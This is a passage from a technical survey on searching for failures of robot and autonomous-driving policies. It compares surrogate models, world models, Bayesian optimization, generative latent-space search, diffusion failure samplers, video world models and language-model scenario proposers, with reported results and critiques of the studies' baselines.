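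The network's gradient can show which variable to change. In the parking task, for example, a scenario specifies the target space, the occupied spaces, and the car's starting position and heading. An early version of the policy may fail to park beside another car, while the finished policy succeeds. If the gradient points to the heading, turning the car around at the start may make the finished policy fail too.

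Biagiola and Tonella tested three policies, which park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright, and drive a small car, DonkeyCar, from camera images. Their method, Indago, uses a surrogate to guide its search for failures. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generates many random scenarios and runs those its surrogate predicts are most likely to fail. The failing scenarios were 78% more diverse, and the resulting behaviour was 74% more diverse. Because both methods use a surrogate, the 50% measures the benefit of guiding the search with it instead of only ranking random scenarios.

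SAMOTA, published in 2022 by Haq, Shin and Briand, tests driving systems. According to *DreamTest*, it guides the search with classical surrogates: polynomials, radial basis functions (sums of bumps centred on chosen scenarios) and Kriging, another name for GP regression. It also pursues many objectives at once, so a single search can look for violations of several requirements.

### Outdated labels and replayed failures

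In 2026, *DreamTest* re-examined Indago's three policies and found two problems with how earlier studies had counted failures. One is that the logged outcomes come from the policy while it was still training. When the finished policy reran 4,547 of the logged parking scenarios, 71 of the recorded failures (about 60%) became successes and only 20 successes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

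For the humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures. These counts are close and each label comes from a single run, so the changes could be largely due to chance variation between rollouts. Either way, a surrogate that predicts the logged outcomes well may predict the finished policy's failures less well.

A search seeded with known failures can also return those same failures. On the driving task, a genetic algorithm guided by *DreamTest*'s surrogate produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 rollouts, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the log. The other 3.8 were new and fell into about one group of similar behaviour. Ranking a fresh pool of 3,000 random tracks with the same surrogate gave 12.2 new failures in about five groups. Counting the copies would give the genetic algorithm a failure rate of 74%, three times that of the ranking method,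 although it found fewer new failures.

Even the stricter count can treat nearly identical failures as different. A failure counts as new unless all its values match those of a logged failure after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny change in the car's starting position is enough. *DreamTest* therefore also grouped the failed rollouts by their trajectories, into every number of groups from 2 to 40. With ranking, its surrogate found failures in the most groups for almost every number of groups on the parking and humanoid tasks. On the driving task, it led only when the failures were split into many groups.

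### A world model and a GP on the same three policies

Indago's network sees only the scenario and the final outcome. *DreamTest*'s surrogate is a world model trained on every step in the log. Given a new scenario, it predicts the policy's actions and their effects one step at a time, without running either the policy or the simulator. At each step *t* it predicts the probability *e*ₜ that the rollout ends there and the probability *y*ₜ that such an ending is a failure. The score for one imagined rollout is

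$$s=\sum_t e_t\,y_t$$

If the rollout has a 30% chance of ending in a likely crash (*y* = 0.9) and a 70% chance of ending in a likely success (*y* = 0.1), the score is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. The method averages this score over several imagined rollouts.

Imagining the rollout helps most when the outcome depends on a long series of interactions. *DreamTest* used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each surrogate ranked failures above successes. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. On the driving task, it was 0.39 with imagined rollouts and 0.18 when a simple classifier used only the world model's internal representation of the scenario. On the humanoid task, it hardly changed (0.210 and 0.205). A humanoid scenario specifies the initial positions and velocities of the joints, which largely determine whether the robot will fall.

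The same experiment also provides a GP comparison on a walking robot and two driving policies. In the next table, each surrogate is an average of ten models and ranks random candidates. The figures are new failures in 50 rollouts, averaged over ten runs:

| Policy | Numbers per scenario | No surrogate, random scenarios | GP | Indago's network | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
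| Humanoid | 47 | at most 4.0 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | 24 | at most 0.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

The GP found more failures than random sampling on all three tasks, but far fewer than the world model. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was fitted to only 2,000 or 3,000 logged scenarios, though the log held 5,000 to 12,000 episodes. More importantly, all the surrogates stayed fixed during the search, and the search did not use their uncertainty to decide where to explore, so this was not Bayesian optimization. The result shows how well a GP predicts failures from a training log, but it is little evidence of how well a GP would choose rollouts one at a time.

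The random baseline on the driving task is also puzzling. The finished policy failed on 12.8% of logged tracks when it ran them again, or about six in 50, but newly generated random tracks produced fewer than one failure in 50. The two sets of tracks apparently differ in difficulty, so the very large gain over random sampling on this task is less certain than the gain over the other surrogates.

No search algorithm was best on every task. With the world model, hill climbing raised the failure count from 6.6 to 14.5 on parking but lowered it from 12.2 to 4.7 on driving. With the best search algorithm for each surrogate, the world model found 29% more new failures than the next-best surrogate on parking, 22% more on the humanoid and 79% more on driving, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant.

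### Other replacements for Indago's surrogate

In the bachelor's thesis *Surrogate Reloaded*, Montero González (2025) replaced Indago's network with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Over 50 searches of the parking task, with 50 rollouts each, the Bayesian network found an average of 19.1 failures per search, compared with 15.0 for the original network. Its failures also covered a wider range of behaviour, scoring 76% on the thesis's coverage measure, compared with 43% for the original network.

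The two networks were about equally good at separating failures from successes overall, but they made different errors. When the Bayesian network predicted a failure, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the original. But it caught only 31% of all failures, while the original caught 48%. A search with 50 rollouts can test only a few of the predicted failures, so false alarms hurt it more than missed failures do.

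The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian network, because Montero González picked it from ten versions after trying each one in the search, whereas the original network was fixed. The comparison also had no random baseline, and some of the failures may be replays of the kind that *DreamTest* excluded.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) introduced Indago-Nexus, which kept Indago's surrogate and added scenario diversity as a second objective. In *DreamTest*'s rerun on the parking task, Indago-Nexus found 5.7 new failures in 50 rollouts. Indago's network with a single objective found 5.4 using a genetic algorithm and 4.8 using hill climbing, so rewarding diversity did not reduce the number of failures found. *DreamTest* cites a follow-up from May 2026 that compared five surrogate architectures on all three policies and found that the best choice depended on the task.

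All these methods need a log of the policy's own rollouts across many scenarios, including some failures. Training a VLA only by imitating demonstrations produces no such log, so the tester would have to run those rollouts in addition to the 50 test rollouts in the tables above.

### Bayesian optimization on small reinforcement-learning policies

An earlier experiment did run the full loop of Bayesian optimization on trained policies. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, followed Ghosh and colleagues in fitting a separate GP to each safety condition, and chose scenarios by expected improvement. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the search removes the area around a tested failure from the space. Each search had 200 rollouts, and the averages are over 20 searches:

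| Policy | What the search varied | Failures in 200 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Starting state, pole mass and length, strength of the push | 174 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Starting angle and two speeds | 80 |
| Two-legged walker | Body angle and two velocities | 41 |
| Lunar lander | Disturbances to position and velocity | 41 |

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta did not run random sampling for comparison, so these numbers don't show that the GP helped. A failure rate of 87% on the pole task could mean that the search was excellent or that the policy failed almost everywhere in the chosen ranges. Failing the test was also not the same as failing the task. The lander, for example, could land successfully and still fail the test by coming down too far from its target.

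To retrain each policy, they first trained a second policy to behave safely from the states just before each failure, then adjusted the original policy towards it. On the pole, walker and lander tasks, another search of 200 rollouts found no failures in the adjusted policy. For the walker, the second policy took 2.8 million training steps and the adjustment took 20,000 more, compared with 8 million steps for training from scratch with the failures included. For the pendulum, the paper's table lists 89 failures after the adjustment, although its text reports none.

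### Thirty thousand runs without Bayesian optimization

ROBOGATE instead relies on a fast simulator. Kim, who works for AgentAI, a company with a commercial interest in such testing, used it to map when a robot arm fails to pick up an object and place it within 3 cm of a target. The controller was a script, not a learned policy. Tests on the Franka arm, which has a two-fingered gripper, varied friction, mass, centre of mass, object size, errors in the joint positions, the number of obstacles, object shape and placement.

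The first stage ran 20,000 scenarios spread evenly by Latin hypercube sampling, half on the Franka and half on a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. The UR5e tests varied only five factors. The second stage ran another 10,000 on the Franka alone:

1. Divide the range of each continuous factor into ten equal intervals.
2. Compute the success rate in each interval from the first stage.
3. Keep the range covered by intervals with a success rate between 30% and 70%.
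4. Spread the new scenarios over the combined ranges, with 30% of them reserved for slippery, heavy objects.

The Franka's failure rate fell from 66.7% in the first stage to 36.2% in the second. The second stage targeted the boundary between success and failure rather than as many failures as possible, so the lower rate does not mean it performed badly. It did only moderately well at finding the boundary, since just 31% of the new runs fell in the zone where success rates are between 30% and 70%.

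Kim fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula for the probability of failure, to the results. The chance that it gave a random failed run a higher risk than a random successful one rose from 75.4% to 78.0% after the second stage. The second figure comes from twice as many Franka runs, so the improvement may not be due to where the added runs were placed. Kim also compares the two-stage method with spreading all 20,000 runs evenly or placing them all near the boundary. However, the figure for even sampling is identical to the one for the 10,000 first-stage runs, and the figure for boundary sampling is an estimate. Kim announces a comparison with Bayesian optimization, but the paper contains no Bayesian optimization runs.

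The map itself is easy to use. For an object of mass *m* in kilograms, the fitted model puts the boundary at a friction coefficient of

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

This gives 0.43 for a 100 g object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, though the paper's text gives 0.62 for the second. Below the calculated value, the model predicts the arm will fail more often than it succeeds. The formula averages over the other six factors, so it can't identify a narrow failure region that depends on, say, one shape in one position.

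### One policy in two simulators

Kim also ran seven VLAs on 68 separate scenarios in the simulator Isaac Sim. The scenarios ranged from ordinary scenes to ones with transparent objects, dim light or slippery surfaces. All seven VLAs failed every scenario, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68. One of the VLAs was a version of GR00T N1.6 fine-tuned on demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in the simulator MuJoCo. It succeeded in 97.65% of its LIBERO tests but missed the object every time in Isaac Sim.

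Kim attributes the gap to differences in rendering, contact physics, objects and cameras. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show which one mattered, or whether changing the simulator alone would have been enough to cause the gap. Another possible cause is how the tests connected the models to the simulator. GR00T N1.6 was trained on images from two cameras, whereas the Isaac Sim set-up supplied images captured from the screen, and a separate program converted the model's outputs into joint movements. The scripted controller's success shows that the tasks were possible, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the images, because the script already had the object's position.

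A failure search can't beat random sampling on a policy that fails everywhere, so the tester should first check that the policy succeeds under ordinary conditions in the chosen simulator. A fixed list of difficult cases can also miss failures that are common elsewhere. A scripted controller passed all 68 hand-designed scenarios but, on the same arm, failed two thirds of the scenarios spread over the wider ranges.

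### When the surrogate takes longer than it saves

ROBOGATE's first 20,000 runs took about nine hours on one graphics card, or 1.6 seconds each. At that speed, the time a surrogate needs can matter more than the rollouts it saves. Let *r* be the time per rollout, *p* the failure rate of random sampling and *q* that of the guided search. Random sampling takes *r*/*p* seconds per failure. If fitting and querying the surrogate takes *c* seconds per rollout, and preparing it takes *F* seconds spread over *N* rollouts, the guided search takes (*r* + *c* + *F*/*N*)/*q* seconds per failure. It is faster only if

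$$c+\frac{F}{N}<r\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)$$

The right-hand side is the most time per rollout that the surrogate may take:

| Policy and search | *p* | *q* | Limit with 1.6 s rollouts | Limit with 60 s rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, mixed score | 54.0% | 73.7% | 0.6 s | 22 s |
| GR00T N1.6, sorted forest | 35.6% | 65.3% | 1.3 s | 50 s |
| Scripted Franka, perfect search | 66.7% | 100% | 0.8 s | 30 s |
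| Parking, world model with hill climbing | 1% | 29% | 45 s | 28 min |

Random sampling finds a failure on the Franka every 2.4 seconds. Even a search that found a failure in every rollout would be faster only if it added less than 0.8 seconds of computation per rollout. FATE-VLA's small forest, fitted to at most 200 results, is about the most complex surrogate worth using in such a case.

The time needed to fit an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of results, so a fit that takes 0.1 seconds with 1,000 results takes 100 seconds with 10,000. Refitting after each of 10,000 rollouts would take about 69 hours in total, compared with 4.5 hours for the simulations. Refitting only once every 1,000 rollouts would reduce the 69 hours to about five minutes, but the tester would then choose each batch of 1,000 scenarios without learning from any results within that batch.

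A surrogate can still be useful in fast simulation when failures are rare. If a policy fails in one of every 1,000 scenarios, random sampling at 1.6 seconds per rollout takes about 27 minutes to find each failure. If it fails in one in a million, each failure takes nearly 19 days to find. A surrogate is least useful when rollouts are fast and failures are common, as they were for the Franka.

A search that needs far fewer rollouts than random sampling can still take longer once preparation time is counted. Training the ten world models for the parking task took about 200 minutes, and hill climbing took another 30 to 60 minutes for 50 rollouts. The search found 14.5 new failures, and random sampling would need about 1,450 rollouts to find as many. On a single machine, random sampling is faster if a rollout takes less than about ten seconds. If the tester reuses the models for ten such searches,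 that threshold falls to about three seconds.

At least one of *DreamTest*'s simulators is faster than that. In the quickest environment, a full campaign of 50 rollouts, including ranking, took about two minutes, so each rollout took at most 2.4 seconds. Counting training time, random sampling would probably have found more failures per hour there. With a simulator that takes a minute per rollout, the world model would easily find more.

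The cost of choosing each scenario also decides the result in a recent driving comparison. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to drive one car so that the cars behind it crash into each other while it stays safe. The tested cars used conventional cruise control with lane changing. The alternative was cross-entropy search, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the scenarios with the worst outcomes. Neither method used a GP, and there was no random baseline. The averages are over four repeats with 1,000 simulations each:

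| Scenario | Method | Failures | Time per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane line of cars | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 s | 528 |
| Single-lane line of cars | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 s | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 s | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 s | 77 |

On the multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found 31% more failures than cross-entropy search in the same number of simulations, so Chang and colleagues called it more sample-efficient there. But each of its simulations took more than three times as long, so cross-entropy search would find about two and a half times as many failures in an hour.

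## Searching the latent space of generative scene models

A cluttered table can easily have more parameters than a Gaussian process (GP) can search. Ten objects with two coordinates and an angle each make 30 numbers, and the lighting and camera add about ten more. Many combinations are also useless as tests because objects overlap. If ten round objects, each 10 cm across, are placed at random on a table one metre square, at least two overlap about three quarters of the time.

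A generative model trained on real or simulated scenes learns which arrangements occur, and it may describe them with far fewer numbers than a full description would need. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses a model that describes each driving scenario with ten numbers. The random embeddings from the benchmark section also reduce the number of search variables, but they don't account for which scenes are plausible.

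### The search objective

The short list of numbers is called the latent code *z*, and the decoder *G* is the network that turns it into a full scene *G*(*z*). In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the decoder learns together with an encoder, which compresses each training scene into a small cloud of codes. Training keeps these codes close to a known distribution *p*(*z*), usually a standard normal distribution, so that random codes decode into plausible scenes. The tester then looks for the code that minimizes

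$$f(G(z))-\lambda\log p(z)$$

Here *f* is the safety margin and λ is a weight. The first term favours failures, and the second penalizes improbable codes so that the search doesn't end in an unrealistic scene, such as one where the vase is halfway inside the table. For a standard normal distribution, the penalty is λ‖*z*‖²/2 plus a constant.

Suppose a code has ten numbers and the search has found two failures. The first has a margin of −2 cm and ‖*z*‖² = 40, and the second has a margin of −0.5 cm and ‖*z*‖² = 10. For random codes, ‖*z*‖² averages 10, and about one in 59,000 reaches 40. With λ = 0.05, the scores are −1 and −0.25, so the more severe failure has the lower score and ranks first. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the more plausible failure ranks first.

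Other search methods can use the same penalty. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent to edit traffic scenes and rewards it for both risk and plausibility, using a generative model such as a VAE to estimate how likely a scene is. In either case, "plausible" means similar to the training data, which may differ from the scenes the robot encounters in use.

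### Bayesian optimization over latent codes

Training the VAE requires scenes but no rollouts. The usual Bayesian optimization loop then follows, except that the GP is fit to latent codes and their margins, and the acquisition function chooses a code instead of a scene.

*GLSO* (2022) searches a latent space of robot bodies with a GP and expected improvement, and allows up to 500 evaluations per terrain. A failure search would decode latent points into scenes instead of bodies. In driving, *AutoODD* (2025) describes earlier work that exposed weaknesses in a car's path-planning software by applying Bayesian optimization to the semantic space of a prompt-controlled traffic simulator.

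The GP assumes that nearby codes have similar margins, which a decoder does not guarantee. Suppose a mug stands to the left of a bowl in one scene and to the right in another. Between the codes for these two scenes, the decoder may have to move the mug through the bowl or make it jump to the other side. The margin can then change abruptly, in addition to any abrupt changes that contact causes.

*Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025), which searches for molecules, avoids this problem by fitting the GP to the molecules themselves. The VAE only proposes candidates, and the method keeps those that the GP predicts will beat the best result so far. A robot tester could likewise fit the surrogate to object positions and use the decoder to generate plausible scenes. The random forest in *FATE-VLA* predicts failures from the object's type and pose, so it could rank decoded scenes of the same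 kind.

### Gradient search needs a differentiable stand-in

Gradient search changes every number in the code at once, in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, so it can handle far longer codes than a GP can. Bayesian optimization needs only the margin of each rollout, but gradient search also needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the code. Computing that gradient requires differentiating through the decoder, the simulator and the policy. If the tester cannot differentiate through one of them, they need a differentiable surrogate for it.

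An early driving system, STRIVE, shows how this works. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, start from a recorded traffic scene and give every vehicle its own latent code. They then repeat four steps:

1. Decode the codes into trajectories for all vehicles, including a predicted trajectory for the car under test.
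2. Run the real planner in this traffic.
3. Adjust the tested car's code so that its predicted trajectory matches what the planner did.
4. Use gradients through the predicted trajectory to move the other vehicles towards a collision, while penalizing improbable codes.

The penalty barely applies to the vehicle closest to colliding. The recorded traffic contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made collisions difficult to produce.

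STRIVE made a rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of the scenes, compared with 1.2% when the same scenes were unchanged. A second optimization found a way to avoid 86.8% of these collisions, and the rest were no use for improving the planner. Each scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes, which works out to about 27 minutes per avoidable collision. Random codes from *p*(*z*) would have been a stricter baseline than unchanged scenes, because they would have shown how much the search itself contributed.

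The learned traffic model made the attacks more realistic. For comparison, Rempe and colleagues optimized a single car's accelerations without the model, against a planner that replayed a recorded drive. That car accelerated about twice as hard as STRIVE's attackers and left the drivable area more often (16.5% of scenes compared with 10.8%).

Planners that drive from camera images are harder to attack, because the gradient would also have to pass through the program that renders the video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) removes the renderer from the search. Its surrogate is a copy of the planner's decision network, plus a small network that feeds it the true positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images. The method optimizes the steering and acceleration of one attacking car directly, without a latent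 code, and uses a quality-diversity archive to keep the attacks varied.

Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. Seyam's group estimates that a gradient-free search that rendered each candidate for the real planner would have taken about 4,300. They rejected 15% of the attacks because no escape route existed.

The scenes also exposed weaknesses in the real planners. After training on them, one planner's collision rate in a separate test simulator fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and another's fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. When the second planner trained on scenes generated against the first planner, its rate fell by only 6.7 points instead of 18.3. A surrogate that receives true positions cannot find failures of vision. Seyam and colleagues justify using true positions by noting that the second planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions.

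### Diffusion models that generate failures

Diffusion models, which some robot policies use to choose actions, can also generate scenes. A tester can steer the noise removal with a network that predicts the chance of failure, *p*_fail. After each denoising step, the method shifts the unfinished sample *x* towards a higher predicted chance:

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{denoise}(x)+\eta\,\nabla_x\log p_{\text{fail}}(x)$$

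The constant η sets the steering strength. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one such system, AdvDiffuser, which uses a learned collision reward to steer the latent code for the other vehicles' movements.

Another approach retrains the generator until most of its samples are failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, generate disturbances such as sensor noise instead of scenes. Their diffusion model takes a desired margin as input:

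1. Simulate 10,000 random disturbances and train the model on them and their margins.
2. Ask the model for disturbances with margins between the current threshold and failure, and simulate another 10,000.
3. Lower the threshold to the value that the worst 30% or 50% of the new samples reach.
4. Retrain on the results below the previous threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

The comparison methods had the same number of simulations, up to 100,000. One was a cross-entropy search that samples from two normal distributions. The other was adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbance at each moment. Coverage is the share of 1,000 known failures that have a generated sample nearby:

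| System | Method | Samples that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 numbers | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16, 1,200 numbers | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but kept finding nearly the same failure. Random sampling would rarely find a failure, since only about one landing in 1.8 million fails. For the F-16, about one flight in 9,000 fails, so collecting 1,000 failures takes about 9 million random simulations. The diffusion method needs just over 100,000, including those used for training. With one-minute rollouts, 100,000 simulations would still take 69 days on one machine, so the method suits fast simulators.

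A generator trained on the failures it finds can also end up producing mostly one kind of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), most failures of a car at an intersection involved vehicles coming from the north. These failures soon dominated the training data and the model overlooked the other directions, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports failure rates of up to 21% in a similar test. Its diffusion model produced failures at a higher rate than cross-entropy search in every scenario except the one with traffic from the north.

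*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on simulated and real data to turn ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones in latent space.

### Why the most probable code is not typical

The penalty ‖*z*‖²/2 pulls the search towards a code of all zeros, which has the highest probability density. This is a mistake when the code is long, because the region around zero is so small that random codes almost never land there, and the generator has therefore had almost no training on codes from that region. With 100 numbers, the length ‖*z*‖ of a random code is almost always close to √100 = 10, and the chance that it is below 5 is less than one in ten trillion.

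In general, random codes with *d* numbers have lengths close to √*d*. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) shows the effect on an image generator with √*d* = 128. The images got worse as the length moved away from 128 in either direction. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, who search the noise of video generators, therefore penalize the distance from the typical length:

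$$\left(\lVert z\rVert-\sqrt d\right)^2$$

*Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that the right length is necessary but not sufficient. A code of 100 ones has a length of exactly 10 but looks nothing like random noise. Seo's group adds two terms that penalize correlations between the numbers, as well as patterns that repeat across the image. In a test with a simulated car, they scored how far generated images were from the training data. The score was 167 without steering, 172 with steering and all three terms, and 697 with steering alone.

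### Video models as test simulators

The methods above still run the policy in an ordinary simulator. A video world model can replace the simulator as well, so the tester doesn't need a physics engine or a 3D model of each object. The policy receives a generated camera image and outputs an action, the model generates the next images from that action, and the cycle repeats. A person or a vision-language model then judges whether the policy completed the task.

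Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared such a system with more than 1,600 real trials in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The video model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, though it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most reduce one policy's success rate, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real rates.

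The team then looked for unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to images of the scene, and reproduced examples on the real robot. A language model filtered the proposed scenes before the policy ran, so earlier results did not guide the search.

Seo and colleagues do guide the search, but they vary what happens after the robot acts rather than the starting scene. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, the beans may or may not spill, and the generator's initial noise determines which outcome the video shows. Their method has four steps:

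1. Generate a video of the robot's planned actions from random noise.
2. Ask a vision-language model whether the failure happened, and use the difference between its log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" as a score.
3. Change the noise to raise this score, while keeping it typical.
4. Generate a new video and repeat, for 10 steps in manipulation or 20 in driving.

The noise for the robot arm consists of 57,600 numbers, too many for an ordinary Gaussian process. The method saves memory by approximating the gradient instead of tracing it through every denoising step.

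The video model correctly predicted failure in 54% of 100 recorded failures from six manipulation tasks with random generation, and in 94% with steering. The steered model also predicted failure for some recorded successes. Some of these may have been risky actions that happened to work, and others false alarms. When the researchers fine-tuned a robot policy with less weight on demonstrations that failed in the steered videos, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

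Current video models take several minutes to generate each prediction, so ten steps can take half an hour or more, while a real rollout often takes a minute or two. The method can prevent damage to the robot and its surroundings, but it may not save time.

### Video models blur the failure boundary

Most studies of world models test whether the models rank policies correctly. *WorldGym* (2025) reports that its model preserves the ranking, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds such rankings useful even though predicted and real success rates do not always match. A failure search instead needs a model that predicts how one policy's success changes from scene to scene.

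Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested this with seven world models. They first used an ordinary simulator to find 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policy in each world model, ten times per scene, and checked whether the model identified the harder scene:

| What changed | Worst world model | Best world model | Ordinary simulator, run again |
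|---|---|---|---|
| Object position | 49% | 69% | 100% |
| Object orientation | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| Object size | 29% | 76% | 100% |

A prediction of no difference counted as wrong, so guessing would score somewhat below 50%. The models also underestimated the size of the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

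Errors like these would mislead a guided search. If a world model understates a sharp drop in success, the surrogate's predictions give little reason to run more rollouts there. Ctrl-World, the model that Seo's group steered for manipulation, identified the harder orientation only 36% of the time. But Seo's group fine-tuned its own version on its six tasks, so the figure may not apply to that version.

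Models can also get the cause of a failure wrong. In one task, sorting blocks by size, 66% of a policy's rollouts in the ordinary simulator failed while grasping the small block, and 16% failed while placing it. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. A tester who used the world model to sort failures by stage would have tried to fix the wrong part of the policy.

### Repairing invalid scenes

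Even a well-trained decoder can produce overlapping or floating objects. A tester can discard such scenes or repair them, for example by pushing overlapping objects apart and running the physics simulation until everything comes to rest. Repair changes the scene, so the surrogate should take the repaired positions as input. Otherwise, two codes that lead to the same repaired scene would be treated as different tests.

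A generator can also place objects well enough to need little repair. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (2025) trains a diffusion model to choose objects from a fixed library and place them in a scene, then uses tree search to look for scenes with as many physically feasible objects as possible. For a table of dim sum, the search reached 34 objects, matching the largest training scene and about twice the training average of 17.1. The researchers loaded generated scenes into an ordinary robot simulator and steered a robot through pick-and-place tasks without correcting the scenes by hand. The same search could use a policy's margin as its objective instead of the number of objects.

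A physically possible scene can still be an invalid test. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five generators of test images for classifiers. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images, but some no longer matched their labels. In a robot test, the generator might turn the red cup orange while the instruction still says "pick up the red cup". If the policy then didn't pick up the cup, the test would count that as a failure.

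Some methods keep test cases valid without a learned model of plausible scenes. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deforms an object within limits set by the user, looking for shapes that a policy can't handle. On a real arm, these shapes reduced the success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%.

### Generator errors and unreachable failures

The more a search optimizes, the more likely it is to find an error in the generator instead of a weakness in the policy. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) shows this for robots that plan with a world model. The planner tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, looking for the one with the best predicted outcome. Longer searches could end in plans that had good predicted outcomes but failed in the simulator, and no score that the researchers tried reliably identified them. A failure search can make the opposite error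 and find scenes where the policy fails only in the world model. The tester therefore has to reproduce every failure in an ordinary simulator or on the robot before counting it.

Testing the world model first can show where not to trust it. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for starting states and actions that repeatedly make a model's predictions go wrong. Its specialized search helped most when several kinds of factors interacted, while standard search did about as well in simpler spaces.

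Conversely, the generator may be unable to produce some real failures. Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model towards a crash when it had not been trained on collisions. In one example, the other car vanished instead of being hit. After training on crash videos, the model could show the collision. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) goes further and trains its VAE only on risky situations, so that ordinary driving doesn't dominate the latent space. Both approaches need recordings of similar failures. Robot testers often have few of these, and none for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

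## Language models as proposers of test scenarios

Unlike a scene generator, a large language model such as GPT-5 can propose scenes without recordings of similar situations, because its training text already covers spilled drinks, sun glare and glass that cameras fail to see. Before running any rollouts, a tester can describe the robot and its task in words and ask for scenes that might make it fail. The answers are also easier to read than a latent code, which is only a list of numbers. For example, "a clear glass vase near the target, with a bright window behind it" gives an engineer a hypothesis to check. The language model can also suggest which factors to vary, a decision that Bayesian optimization (BO) leaves to the tester.

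### Four places in the loop

An early system that put a language model inside BO was LLAMBO, which Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, used to tune the settings of machine-learning programs. Its prompts combine a description of the problem, the results so far and an instruction. LLAMBO uses the language model for first points, proposals and predictions. A prior over where failures lie is a fourth possible use. In a robot test, the following would pass back and forth:

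| Role | Text sent to the language model | What it returns | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scenarios | Task, factors and their ranges | A short list of scenes | The simulator runs them and the surrogate fits the margins |
| Prior | The same | Weights for parts of each range, or code for a kernel | The acquisition function or the Gaussian process (GP) uses them |
| Proposals | The same, plus past scenes and margins | New candidate scenes | The surrogate ranks them and the simulator runs the best |
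| Surrogate | The same, plus one untried scene | A predicted margin | The search compares predictions and picks a scene to run |

**First scenarios.** LLAMBO used GPT-3.5 to propose five starting points, then ran 25 ordinary trials. On average, these searches did better than those with random or evenly spread starts, most clearly in the first few trials. The proposed points were less varied than random ones. Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, confirmed the early gain with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, but their starting points were more varied than random ones. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), which also concerns software tuning, requests both good and poor points so that the surrogate can learn the boundary between them early. A robot tester could likewise request some scenes where the robot is expected to fail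 and some where it is expected to pass.

A language model can help set the optimizer's prior. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes CAKE, which has a language model construct the GP's kernel for the task. A simpler option is to ask the model for weights, such as 5 for friction below 0.3 and 1 elsewhere, and use them as the prior in πBO, where the influence of a wrong guess fades as results come in.

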